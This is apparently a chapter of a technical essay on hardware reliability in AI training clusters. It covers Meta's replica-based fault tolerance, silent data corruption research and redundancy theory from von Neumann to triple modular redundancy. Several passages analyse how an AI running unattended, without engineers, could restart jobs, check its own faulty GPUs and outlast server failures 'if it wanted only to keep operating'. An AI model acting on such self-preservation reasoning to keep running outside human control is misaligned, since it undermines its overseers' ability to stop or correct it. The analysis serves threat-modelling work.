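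Many clusters take longer than a minute to save. On RSC-1 and RSC-2 a save took about five minutes, and larger jobs typically saved once an hour. With five-minute saves and a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval between saves would be 13.4 minutes, and the job would lose roughly three quarters of its time. Operators of large clusters therefore need fast saves as well as reliable parts. Meta shortened its saves and restarts for Llama 3, and the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The later job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, despite an interruption about every two and a half hours.

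Neither row of the table includes restart time. If a restart takes ten minutes, restarts take up another 5% of the total time when failures come every 186 minutes, and roughly half when they come every 18 minutes.

Larger jobs fail more often and also take longer to restart. Meta's engineers found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding replacement GPUs could take up to five minutes, although keeping a few on standby shortened this considerably. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to load data and compile code. In total, a restart at the largest size took up to ten minutes.

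### Restarting only the part that failed

Meta's fault-tolerant method avoids stopping the whole job. The engineers divide the GPUs into replicas that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. In the largest test, 98,304 GPUs in four buildings formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. A replica is still a series system, because it needs all its GPUs. But the replicas depend on each other only when they exchange gradients at the end of a step, so the others can keep training if one fails.

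When a GPU fails, the job goes through five stages:

1. The other replicas wait for gradients that do not arrive. After 60 seconds, the length of about three normal steps, the software treats the replica with the broken GPU as failed.
2. The failure may have interrupted the exchange halfway, so that some GPUs have the complete gradients and others do not. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs finished the exchange. If they did, it updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
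3. The surviving replicas rebuild their communication group without the failed one and continue training. With 11 of 12 replicas, the job runs at about 92% of its full speed.
4. Meanwhile, the software finds a replacement for the broken GPU and restarts the failed replica.
5. The restarted replica catches up and joins the others.

In the last stage, while the healthy replicas work on, say, step 100, the returning replica copies their parameters as they stood after step 99. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged, and receives the same sum as the others. All 12 replicas then apply the same change to the same parameters, so they are identical at the start of step 101, and the returning replica does not have to repeat the steps it missed.

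Because the replica copies its parameters from a working neighbour, the job rarely needs a checkpoint from storage. Meta's job saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to restart. A conventional job that saved so infrequently would make little progress with a failure every 18 minutes. If failures came at random, it would have only a 16% chance of reaching the next checkpoint without a failure.

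With smaller replicas, each failure would remove less computing power. But every replica has to hold the complete model, and a replica with fewer GPUs has less memory. After testing different numbers, Meta's engineers settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

### From 44% to 80%

Meta's headline result is that the method raises effective training time at about 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%. Both percentages are calculations. They assume a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart. With a conventional restart, the whole job stops for those ten minutes:

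(18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

With the new method, the whole job stops for three minutes, runs with 11 replicas for seven and then runs with all 12 for eight:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The three-minute figure is partly measured and partly expected. In a single short test on the 98,304 GPUs, the engineers killed one replica. The job stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, nearly five minutes in all. They traced 90 seconds to a bug and to software that smooths changes in power use. They had since found remedies for both but had not repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives 72%.

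The calculation for the conventional method also assumes failures arrive exactly 18 minutes apart. If they arrived at random at the same average rate, some gaps would be much longer, and e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time would remain for training. The new method's result would barely change, at about 81%. The gain would then be smaller than in Meta's figures, although these calculations still leave out the work since the last checkpoint that a conventional job loses when it fails.

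The gain also shrinks if failures are less frequent. Keeping Meta's other assumptions, one gets:

| Time between failures | Conventional restart | Fault-tolerant method |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

Even in the last row, the method would save a lot of computing time. But a conventional job would still work, so it is hard to argue from today's failure rates that 100,000 GPUs are too many to train a model on.

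A model might also turn out worse if replicas keep dropping out, since some steps then use less data. The full-scale test was too short to settle this, so Meta's engineers trained smaller models on 256 GPUs. These had three billion active parameters, while the models in the large test had several trillion. In the harshest small experiments, three replicas at a time were missing for 4,000 steps. Training fluctuated more, but the models ended up about as good as those trained without failures. The engineers acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not carry over to 100,000, and add that almost nobody can afford to repeat a full-sized run for comparison.

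### Restarts with and without engineers

During 54 days of Llama 3's training, only three interruptions needed significant work from engineers. Software handled the others, mostly by finding the faulty machine, excluding it and restarting the job on the remaining machines.

Kokolis and colleagues report that software on Meta's research clusters checks every node at least every five minutes. If a GPU is no longer detected or its memory has an error that the hardware can't correct, the software immediately removes the node and restarts the job elsewhere. For less serious problems, it waits until the job has finished before removing the node.

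Jobs can still get stuck in a loop of failures. One job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times and, because it had high priority, pushed other jobs off their GPUs 548 times. In the 504-GPU cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node. When a few bad machines cause much of the trouble, a cluster can avoid much of it by excluding them. However, each exclusion uses up a working spare, and that cluster had three.

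Finding the bad node is often the hardest part. Meta built a tool that records which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding up the rest. Engineers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few servers in the rest, though real failures can be harder to trace. In production at ByteDance, the tool that Deng and colleagues built detected a problem within 15 seconds in 90% of cases, but identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in only 60%.

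Automatic restarts also fail fairly often. *From Detection to Recovery* examines 12 cases in which software kept retrying a job after a failure, typically every 11 minutes. The software made 73 attempts in total and got the job running again in four cases (33.3%), while manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. This comparison is weak because it includes only four automatic successes, and people may have handled the harder cases. Retrying also cannot help if the cause of the failure persists.

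Engineers were still needed mainly for problems that gave no clear signal or that nobody had seen before. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, the 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers came from only seven servers, but tracing them took from several hours to several days. On Microsoft's new accelerators, many faults had no defined error code, so experts had to read logs by hand. Once they understood a fault, they could set up the software to detect it. The average time to recover a job fell from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes. In the 504-GPU cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 nodes ran together, and five organisations had to pool their data to diagnose it.

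Some teams restart training jobs by hand simply because they have not automated the process. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that the developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, had to submit a new job after every interruption, although the cluster's scheduling software could easily have queued the next job in advance.

These records weaken the premise that only people can make repairs, at least for restarts. An AI running as unattended software would already have tools to handle most interruptions. It would still have to diagnose the rare, unfamiliar faults that now take engineers days. It would also eventually run out of spares if nobody replaced the excluded machines.

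### Running a finished model

Training is the most demanding case because so many GPUs have to work together. Once a model is finished, operators serve it by running copies that answer requests. Each copy needs only enough GPUs to hold the model and runs independently of the others. If a copy fails, it loses the requests it was working on, but the operators' software can send new requests to the other copies. The parameters no longer change, so a replacement copy can load them from the same file without repeating any training.

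If 12,500 servers each ran one copy of a model on eight GPUs and failed at the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, about 29 copies would fail each day, or one every 50 minutes. If each copy took ten minutes to restart, an average of only 0.2 copies would be down at any moment. Even if each failed server took 12 hours to return, about 14 copies would be down, or 0.1% of the total. At the same failure rate, a single training job using all the servers would stop every 50 minutes.

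Larger models need several servers per copy, and a copy fails if any one of its servers fails. At the same failure rate per server, a copy on four servers would fail four times as often as a copy on one, or about every 109 days. It would still run far longer between failures than any large training job.

Records from small jobs support the same conclusion, although those jobs were mostly research rather than serving. Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of 47.7 days for jobs on eight GPUs, while RSC-1's overall failure rate would imply 154 days. They found that small jobs fail less predictably, mostly because of how researchers use them. Hardware and other infrastructure failures affected only 0.2% of all jobs on RSC-1, but the affected jobs included many of the largest and together accounted for 18.7% of the cluster's running time.

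An AI that wanted only to keep operating would need enough working servers for at least one copy of itself, along with power, cooling and a network. It would not need to train a new model on 100,000 GPUs, so the intervals of 18 to 50 minutes are a poor guide to how long it could run. As with Frontier, permanent failures matter more, and so does any single cause that could stop all the copies at once.

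## Hardware faults that give wrong answers without stopping

Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without causing a crash or an alarm. It is harder to deal with than a crash. Software can route work around a crashed server, but nothing marks a server that returns wrong results as broken, so other servers keep using them. Silent data corruption caused only six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during Llama 3's training, but that count includes only the cases Meta noticed.

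### How a chip computes wrongly without an alarm

A processor sends electrical signals through chains of transistors and, at each tick of its clock, stores whatever has arrived at the end of each chain. If a flaw makes one transistor slightly slow, a signal can arrive too late, and the processor stores the wrong bit. The processor then continues with the wrong number because it has no second result to compare with the first. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) includes such timing errors among the defects that arise in design and manufacturing. Factory tests miss some of them because a weak transistor may fail only with certain inputs or at certain temperatures.

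Chips also develop defects with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had produced silent errors. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of them. Another quarter showed errors in the first two months of service, a further tenth within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that long, intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, they usually became more frequent. The records end at about a year, so they give no rate for older GPUs.

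Radiation can flip a bit without damaging the chip. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors of this kind as comparatively rare on the ground, though they matter more for computers in orbit.

Error-correcting memory protects stored data by keeping a few extra bits with each block. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more can go undetected. Memory errors are common enough to make this protection worthwhile. Slides by Herault cite a study of Google's data centres in which 8% of memory modules had errors each year. But error-correcting memory can't detect a mistake in arithmetic. If a faulty processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct extra bits for 5, and the number passes every later check. The ByteDance GPUs had error-correcting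 memory, and their errors came from the computing circuits.

### What Google and Meta found in 2021

Most software assumes that a processor either works correctly or stops. Two papers from 2021 showed that this assumption is often false in large fleets.

Meta, then called Facebook, began investigating silent errors in 2018. Dixit and colleagues describe a case in which a program that decompressed files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file with a size of zero. On one server, core 59 (one of the CPU's separate processing units) calculated 1.1^53 and rounded the answer to 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1^52 right. Files therefore went missing from a database, while the server's logs looked normal. Several engineering teams traced the missing files to the server, then to the core, and then to the faulty instruction, in a program with 430,000 lines of machine code.

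Meta later tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of CPUs with silent errors, or very roughly one in a thousand. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a secondary source, attributes the same rate to Meta for newer devices and compares it with one in a million for errors from cosmic rays. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few bad cores per several thousand machines at Google, whose engineers called these cores "mercurial". Meta counted CPUs and Google counted cores, but the rates are of a similar order. The paper adds that a small change to a program can greatly change how often such a core goes wrong, because the defect may affect only one part of the core.

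### What a wrong number does to a neural network

Training software commonly stores numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and seven hold the fraction, which sets its precision. Number the exponent bits from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, explain, flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides it by the same factor. A model parameter of 0.02 would change as follows:

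| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 10^−21, practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10^36 |

Only three of the 16 possible bit flips would more than double this parameter, and only one would make it enormous. A network adds up the effects of thousands of numbers at a time, so a small change in one usually has almost no effect on the sum, but an enormous number outweighs all the others.

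Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the matrix multiplications of a model with 60 million parameters, corrupting about one training step in ten for 1,000 steps. Flips in the fraction and the sign had no measurable effect. Flips in the middle of the exponent raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced invalid values that can halt training.

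How often the fault occurs also matters. Without faults, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. With one damaging kind of flip, the loss was 7.38 when the flip occurred in every step, 4.77 when it occurred in every tenth step, 4.33 in every hundredth, and 4.30 in every thousandth. The model could recover from a wrong number if it had enough correct steps afterwards.

Hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in a GPU's circuits, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit flips that the simulated faults caused, and some faults turned an entire number into zero, infinity or an invalid value.

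The harm a wrong number does also depends on where in the network it occurs. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two small language models. Faults in most of the calculations that produce a prediction raised the loss sharply, but the effect then faded. Faults in the calculations that decide which words the model relates to each other barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Someone watching only for sudden jumps in the loss would miss these more lasting faults. Errors in the gradients were damaging almost wherever they occurred, and in a large job they also spread to every GPU through the summed gradients.

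A faulty server running a finished model can give wrong answers, but it does not change the parameters on other servers, and it can reload its own. Altenbernd and colleagues cite research in which random bit flips degraded language models' output more than earlier work had suggested, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

### Silent corruption in real training runs

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on healthy hardware, so any difference had to come from the fault. In one type of calculation, nearly 3% of the numbers from the worst machine were wrong, while other machines produced no errors.

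The gradients were never off by more than 5.1% overall, and when the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss was almost the same on faulty and healthy machines. The parameters still drifted apart, but this was mostly harmless. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, the models from faulty machines usually scored about as well as those from healthy ones. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every test question wrong, while the model from the healthy machine got 91% right. The same faulty machine produced normal models on two other tasks.

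These were fairly small models. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* describes similar tests with faulty hardware. It reports invalid values during the training of larger models and finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs is the clearest case from a very large model. Seven servers, about one in 570, had corrupted or invalid numbers, and engineers took hours or days to trace them. On one of these servers, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All 32 belonged to a single expert, one of the model's many sub-networks, only a few of which it uses for each word. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, engineers worked out which server held those parameters and then used diagnostic tools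 to identify the fault.

Google expected silent corruption to affect training "every week or two", according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. ByteDance later measured a similar rate with a detector described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The detector found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training, which is one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Most did not trigger the training software's alarms for invalid or infinite numbers.

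All 18 incidents came from 13 permanently faulty GPUs, or about one new faulty GPU a year for every 300 in use. If Meta's job lasted ten weeks and each of the seven servers had one bad GPU, Meta's rate would be about a third as high, but Meta found only the faults that disturbed training or evaluation.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. This roughly doubles the computing needed, so Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculations whose errors are hard to notice later, and monitor the rest for unusual changes in size. Their method made training take 1.65 to 6.76% longer. It relies on a fault not producing the same error twice. None of the incidents Lei and colleagues found recurred on every run, but Meta's core 59 gave the same wrong result for an exponentiation every time. The second calculation has to run on different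 hardware to catch a fault like that.

Operators can save more by repeating only suspicious steps. During the training of Gemini 2.5, Google's software immediately replayed any step with unusual measurements and compared checksums (short codes calculated from the data) from each device to find where the results differed. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of steps were replayed and that 6% of those involved real hardware corruption, which is about one step in 6,700 overall.

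Replay requires software that gives exactly the same result each time. Ordinary training software doesn't, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Zheng and colleagues removed these differences with no measurable loss of speed. Their tool splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares the results at several points, which slows the job by about 3% during the search. It then examines the suspicious group in more detail. ByteDance has used the tool in 40 incidents, and diagnosis now takes less than an hour instead of days.

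Checksums can also detect errors within a matrix multiplication. Suppose that a GPU multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct answer is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. Adding up each row of the matrix first gives 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If the GPU returns (13, 18), its answer adds up to 31, and the mismatch reveals the error. With large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

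In practice, rounding makes the check less reliable. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two totals rarely match exactly even on healthy hardware. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that every such detector therefore needs a tolerance, which must be wide enough to avoid false alarms but narrow enough to catch real errors. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect errors with checksums on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults lay outside the matrix units, which would fit ByteDance's finding that the units for complex mathematical functions fail more often. Lei and colleagues got better results by calculating the checksums at higher precision and rerunning suspicious calculations while the GPUs were idle.

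Periodic screening takes machines out of service for tests, but the tests miss many faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic suite finds about 70% of faulty GPUs and takes more than eight hours. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues also trained a small model 50 times on one GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

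| Method | Measured cost | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating selected calculations (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65–6.76% more time | Faults that repeat the same error |
| Watching parameter updates and repeating suspicious steps (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1% more time | Errors too small to change the updates much |
| Replaying suspicious steps (*Gemini 2.5*) | 0.25% of steps, plus monitoring | Errors that leave the measurements normal |
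| Precise checksums and repeated calculations (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% more time | Errors in unprotected calculations |
| Vendor diagnostics (Lei and colleagues) | Over 8 hours per test | About 30% of faulty GPUs |

### Judging hardware with hardware that may be faulty

All of these checks are computations, so they can be faulty too. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that a fault in the checking circuit can make correct results look wrong, and that software can safely remove GPUs on its own only if false alarms are rare or harmless. If Google's software had discarded a chip after every suspicion instead of replaying the step, it could have lost about 16 healthy chips for each faulty one. An operator can retest discarded chips or order more, but an AI on unattended hardware could not replace the spares it discarded.

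A faulty machine can also pass its own test. Ma and colleagues avoided this by making every comparison on the healthy machine, but they already knew which machine was healthy. Zheng and colleagues assume that no single GPU is reliable and compare groups of them. If two machines disagree, at least one is wrong, and telling which requires a third result, as in majority voting, or a trusted record of the right answer.

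An AI could check its machines by comparing their results, without needing any machine to be certified as perfect. If one machine in a thousand is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that two random machines are both faulty is about one in a million, and they would also have to make the same mistake to agree on a wrong answer. Matching results from separate machines are therefore strong evidence that both are correct, unless all the machines share a design flaw. At the rate Lei and colleagues measured, 100,000 GPUs would develop about 325 silent faults in a year. Even without replacements, nearly all the machines could still check the others, though ageing could raise the fault rate in later years.

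Finding a new kind of fault is harder to automate. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected the hardware. In one case, the engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. The irregular pattern suggested a hardware fault, so they took the suspect machines offline. An AI working without people would have to suspect its own hardware, possibly while running on one of the faulty GPUs. Once it did, it could repeat its diagnosis on separate servers and remove a machine only if the results agreed.

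## What redundancy can do without repair

Comparing the results of several machines is a form of redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs. Lusser's law describes how quickly a machine becomes unreliable if it needs every part to work, and redundancy is the main way to avoid this unreliability. How much redundancy helps depends on whether the parts make occasional errors or fail permanently.

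### Reliable computing with unreliable parts

John von Neumann proved that a machine can compute reliably even if all its parts are unreliable, as long as each part's error probability is below a certain threshold (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, 1952 lectures, published in 1956).

His basic tool is the majority gate, a part with three inputs that outputs whichever value at least two of them carry. Suppose that three copies of a circuit feed one majority gate, and that each copy is independently wrong with probability η. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate itself also makes an error with probability ε, so the probability of a wrong output is:

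η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a three-input majority gate errs 1% of the time and its inputs are each wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs feed another majority gate, the error falls to 1.4%, and with further votes it settles at 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate itself errs 1% of the time. If the gates err one sixth of the time or more, voting makes things worse, and the error drifts towards 50%.

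A computer also has to combine different signals, so their errors can add up. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes. This construction works if each gate errs less than 0.73% of the time, but every additional step needs three copies of everything before it. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, gates for each gate in the original design, and von Neumann called the method impractical.

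His second construction, multiplexing, needs far fewer components. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each computing step, a layer of extra gates pushes the bundle back towards all 1s or all 0s. The layer works only if the wrong wires are scattered at random, so the wires have to be shuffled first.

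Multiplexing works if each gate errs less than 1.07% of the time. With an error rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions about three times in ten billion operations. Doubling the bundle to 20,000 wires reduces this to about one in a billion billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. It would also need about 42,000 gates for each original one. That was far too many for 1952, but the bundles would need to grow only slowly for larger machines. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) explains that the number of gates per original gate grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, a result that Dobrushin and Ortyukov made rigorous after von Neumann's work.

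Mathematicians have since found the exact thresholds for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate:

| Inputs per gate | Highest tolerable error probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |

Hajek and Weller established the error threshold for gates with three inputs, and Evans and Schulman extended the result to all odd numbers of inputs. The two-input case took longer to settle. Evans and Pippenger showed that one common kind of two-input gate can compute anything if its error probability is below (3 − √7)/4, or 8.9%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no mixture of two-input gates can tolerate a higher error probability, and conjectured that the same limit applies to circuits in general. For circuits of three-input gates, the results he reviews place the threshold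 between 16.7% and 21.1%.

Noise also slows computation. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through a proof by Evans and Schulman that noisy circuits need more steps in sequence than perfect ones. For large circuits of three-input gates, the bound is at least 4% more steps if the gates err 1% of the time and at least 68% more if they err 10% of the time.

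Today's chips have error rates far below these limits. ByteDance's detector found about one incident of silent corruption in every two million GPU-hours, and a GPU performs trillions of operations each second. Computers can therefore manage with much less redundancy than von Neumann's scheme requires, for example by using error-correcting memory.

### Gács's self-correcting automaton

Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, pointed out that von Neumann had to assume perfect wiring. The wiring is also so intricate that larger circuits would need longer wires, which are more likely to fail. Gács instead used a cellular automaton, a row or grid of identical simple machines called cells. At each step, every cell updates its state using the same rule, based only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Any error-correcting scheme exists only in the states of the cells,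 so errors can damage the scheme too.

Simple voting fails in a row of cells. Suppose every cell stores a 0 and each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. A single wrong cell corrects itself at the next step. But two adjacent wrong cells stay wrong, because each forms a majority with the other. As errors create more of these groups, the row loses the stored value.

Toom's rule solves the problem on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-east corner of an island of wrong cells has two correct neighbours, so it switches back, and the island shrinks from that corner.

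For a single row of cells, Gács needed a much more elaborate method. Blocks of cells each simulate one cell of a second automaton, blocks of those simulate cells of a third, and so on. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, a later paper by Gács, explains that damage at the next level takes at least two errors close together, so an error probability of ε becomes roughly ε². One in a thousand would become about one in a million at the second level and one in a trillion at the third. The cells constantly repair the block structure, in part by destroying damaged pieces and rebuilding them from their neighbours.

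*Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) calls the automaton "exceptionally large and complicated" and notes that very few people have managed to simulate it. It also calls the automaton stable against any amount of noise, which is too strong, because Gács's theorem requires the error probability to be below a fixed bound. Any finite version eventually loses its stored information, although the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of cells.

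Correcting errors also takes power and cooling. Gács notes that engineers could not build a three-dimensional automaton of this kind to arbitrary size, because every correction produces heat and each cell would need its own route for the heat to escape.

### Errors that pass and parts that stay broken

These theorems assume transient errors, meaning that a gate or cell gives a wrong result in one step and then works normally until its next error. Gács describes this assumption as essential. In 1986 he wrote that permanent failures might matter more in practice but that researchers had not studied them as generally, though he expected many of the same techniques to apply. Unger likewise distinguishes gates that sometimes err from gates that don't work at all, and his proof covers only the first kind. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that a part's error probability never changes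 with time.

Without repair, broken parts accumulate. Suppose that gates last five years on average, fail at a constant rate, and always give the wrong answer once broken. After about two weeks, 0.73% of the gates have broken, which is the limit for von Neumann's first construction. After about 11 months, one in six has broken, and formulas made of three-input gates can no longer compute every function reliably. Redundancy can't keep such a machine working indefinitely, because the share of broken gates eventually passes any threshold.

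An automaton like Gács's can restore damaged information only because its cells still work. It can't repair a burnt-out chip, and neither can a restart from a checkpoint.

### Voting among units that nobody repairs

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied permanent failures in computers for spacecraft and military use, where maintenance during operation was impractical. Suppose that three identical units vote and that each survives a given period with probability p. The trio works if all three survive, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Its reliability is therefore:

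R = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.9, the trio's reliability is 0.972. If p is 0.5, the trio's reliability is also 0.5, and below that the trio is less reliable than a single unit. The formula assumes that the vote-counting circuit never fails. Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, considers this reasonable if that circuit is much simpler than the units.

With a constant failure rate λ, the three units have their first failure after 1/(3λ) on average. The remaining two have theirs after a further 1/(2λ), and then the trio can no longer form a majority. Adding the two times gives:

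trio's MTTF = 1/(3λ) + 1/(2λ) = 5/(6λ)

A single unit's MTTF is 1/λ, so the trio fails sooner on average. If one unit lasts five years on average, the trio lasts about four years and two months. The trio is still worth having for short missions, because its chance of failing in the first month is only 0.08%, compared with 1.7% for a single unit.

Voting works much better if it takes place inside the computer. Lyons and Vanderkulk divided a computer into 60 equal modules, tripled each one and put a vote between each module and the next. The computer then fails only if two copies of the same module fail. The table applies their formulas to a computer that lasts five years on average:

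| Chance of still working after | One computer | Three whole computers voting | 60 modules, each tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98.3% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 year | 82% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 5 years | 37% | 31% | 95% |
| 10 years | 14% | 5% | 83% |
| 20 years | 2% | 0.1% | 49% |

The modular computer has at least three times as many parts as the ordinary one but lasts about four times as long on average. Lusser's law still applies to the 60 groups of modules, since the computer needs every group, but each group is so reliable that the product of their reliabilities stays high. Having many parts therefore doesn't make a machine unreliable if the designer can choose how the parts depend on each other.

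Dividing the computer into more modules adds circuits to count the votes, and these can fail too, so beyond some point further division lowers reliability. If each voting circuit has a 0.1% chance of failing during the first five years, the computer's reliability over that period peaks at 98.8% with 1,000 modules, but this design takes six times as much equipment as the original computer. With 67 modules, the computer reaches 95% with only 3.2 times the equipment.

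### One working unit out of many

Some systems need only one working unit. A finished AI model that fits on one server, for example, could keep running as long as one server in the data centre did. Suppose that n units all run from the start and any one of them is enough. The first failure comes after 1/(nλ) on average, the next after a further 1/((n − 1)λ), and so on until the last unit fails:

MTTF = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/λ

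This sum grows very slowly. For units that last five years on average, the results are:

| Units | Lifetimes of one unit | Average time until the last one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 2.9 | 15 years |
| 100 | 5.2 | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 37 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 72 years |

Doubling a large number of units adds only about 3.5 years to the system's life, because half the units fail in that time. If the system needs more than one unit, it stops sooner. A large cluster that needs a tenth of its servers would last about 11.5 years.

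Even these times are optimistic, because they assume a constant failure rate. Units that wear out like the ageing network links in the earlier example also last five years on average, but fewer of them live much longer than that. The last of 1,000 such units fails after about 15 years instead of 37.

Keeping spares switched off works better, provided that they age more slowly in storage. If they don't age at all, and something reliably switches on the next one whenever the current one fails, n units last n/λ. A thousand units would then last 5,000 years. A small failure rate in storage reduces this greatly:

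| Failure rate in storage, compared with use | Average life of 1,000 units used one at a time |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 years |
| 1% | 1,200 years |
| 10% | 230 years |
| The same | 37 years |

The upper rows are unrealistic for a real data centre, because the switching equipment, power supply and building would also have to last for centuries. They still show that the shelf life of unused parts can matter more than their number.

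### What repair adds

With repair, even three units can last a very long time. Cannon, Keller and colleagues, in *Modeling Common Cause Failures in Systems with Triple Modular Redundancy and Repair*, use a standard model in which a failed unit returns to service at the rate μ, so that the average repair takes 1/μ. The trio's MTTF becomes:

MTTF = 5/(6λ) + μ/(6λ²)

If each unit lasts five years on average and a repair takes a day, λ is 0.2 per year and μ is 365 per year. The first term is about 4 years and the second about 1,520. The trio therefore lasts about 1,500 years on average, compared with about 4 without repair.

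The second term is so large because the trio fails only if a second unit breaks while the first is being repaired. One of the three units fails about every 20 months, and the repair takes a day or so. The chance that one of the other two fails in that time is about 1 in 900, so the trio fails about once every 900 × 20 months, or 1,500 years.

Repair also makes additional units much more useful. *General Solutions for MTTF* extends the same model to larger voting groups. Five units with majority vote and no repair last 3.9 years on average, slightly less than a group of three. With one-day repairs, the five would last about 280,000 years. That figure has no practical meaning as a forecast, since every unit would have to be replaced thousands of times by something that never failed.

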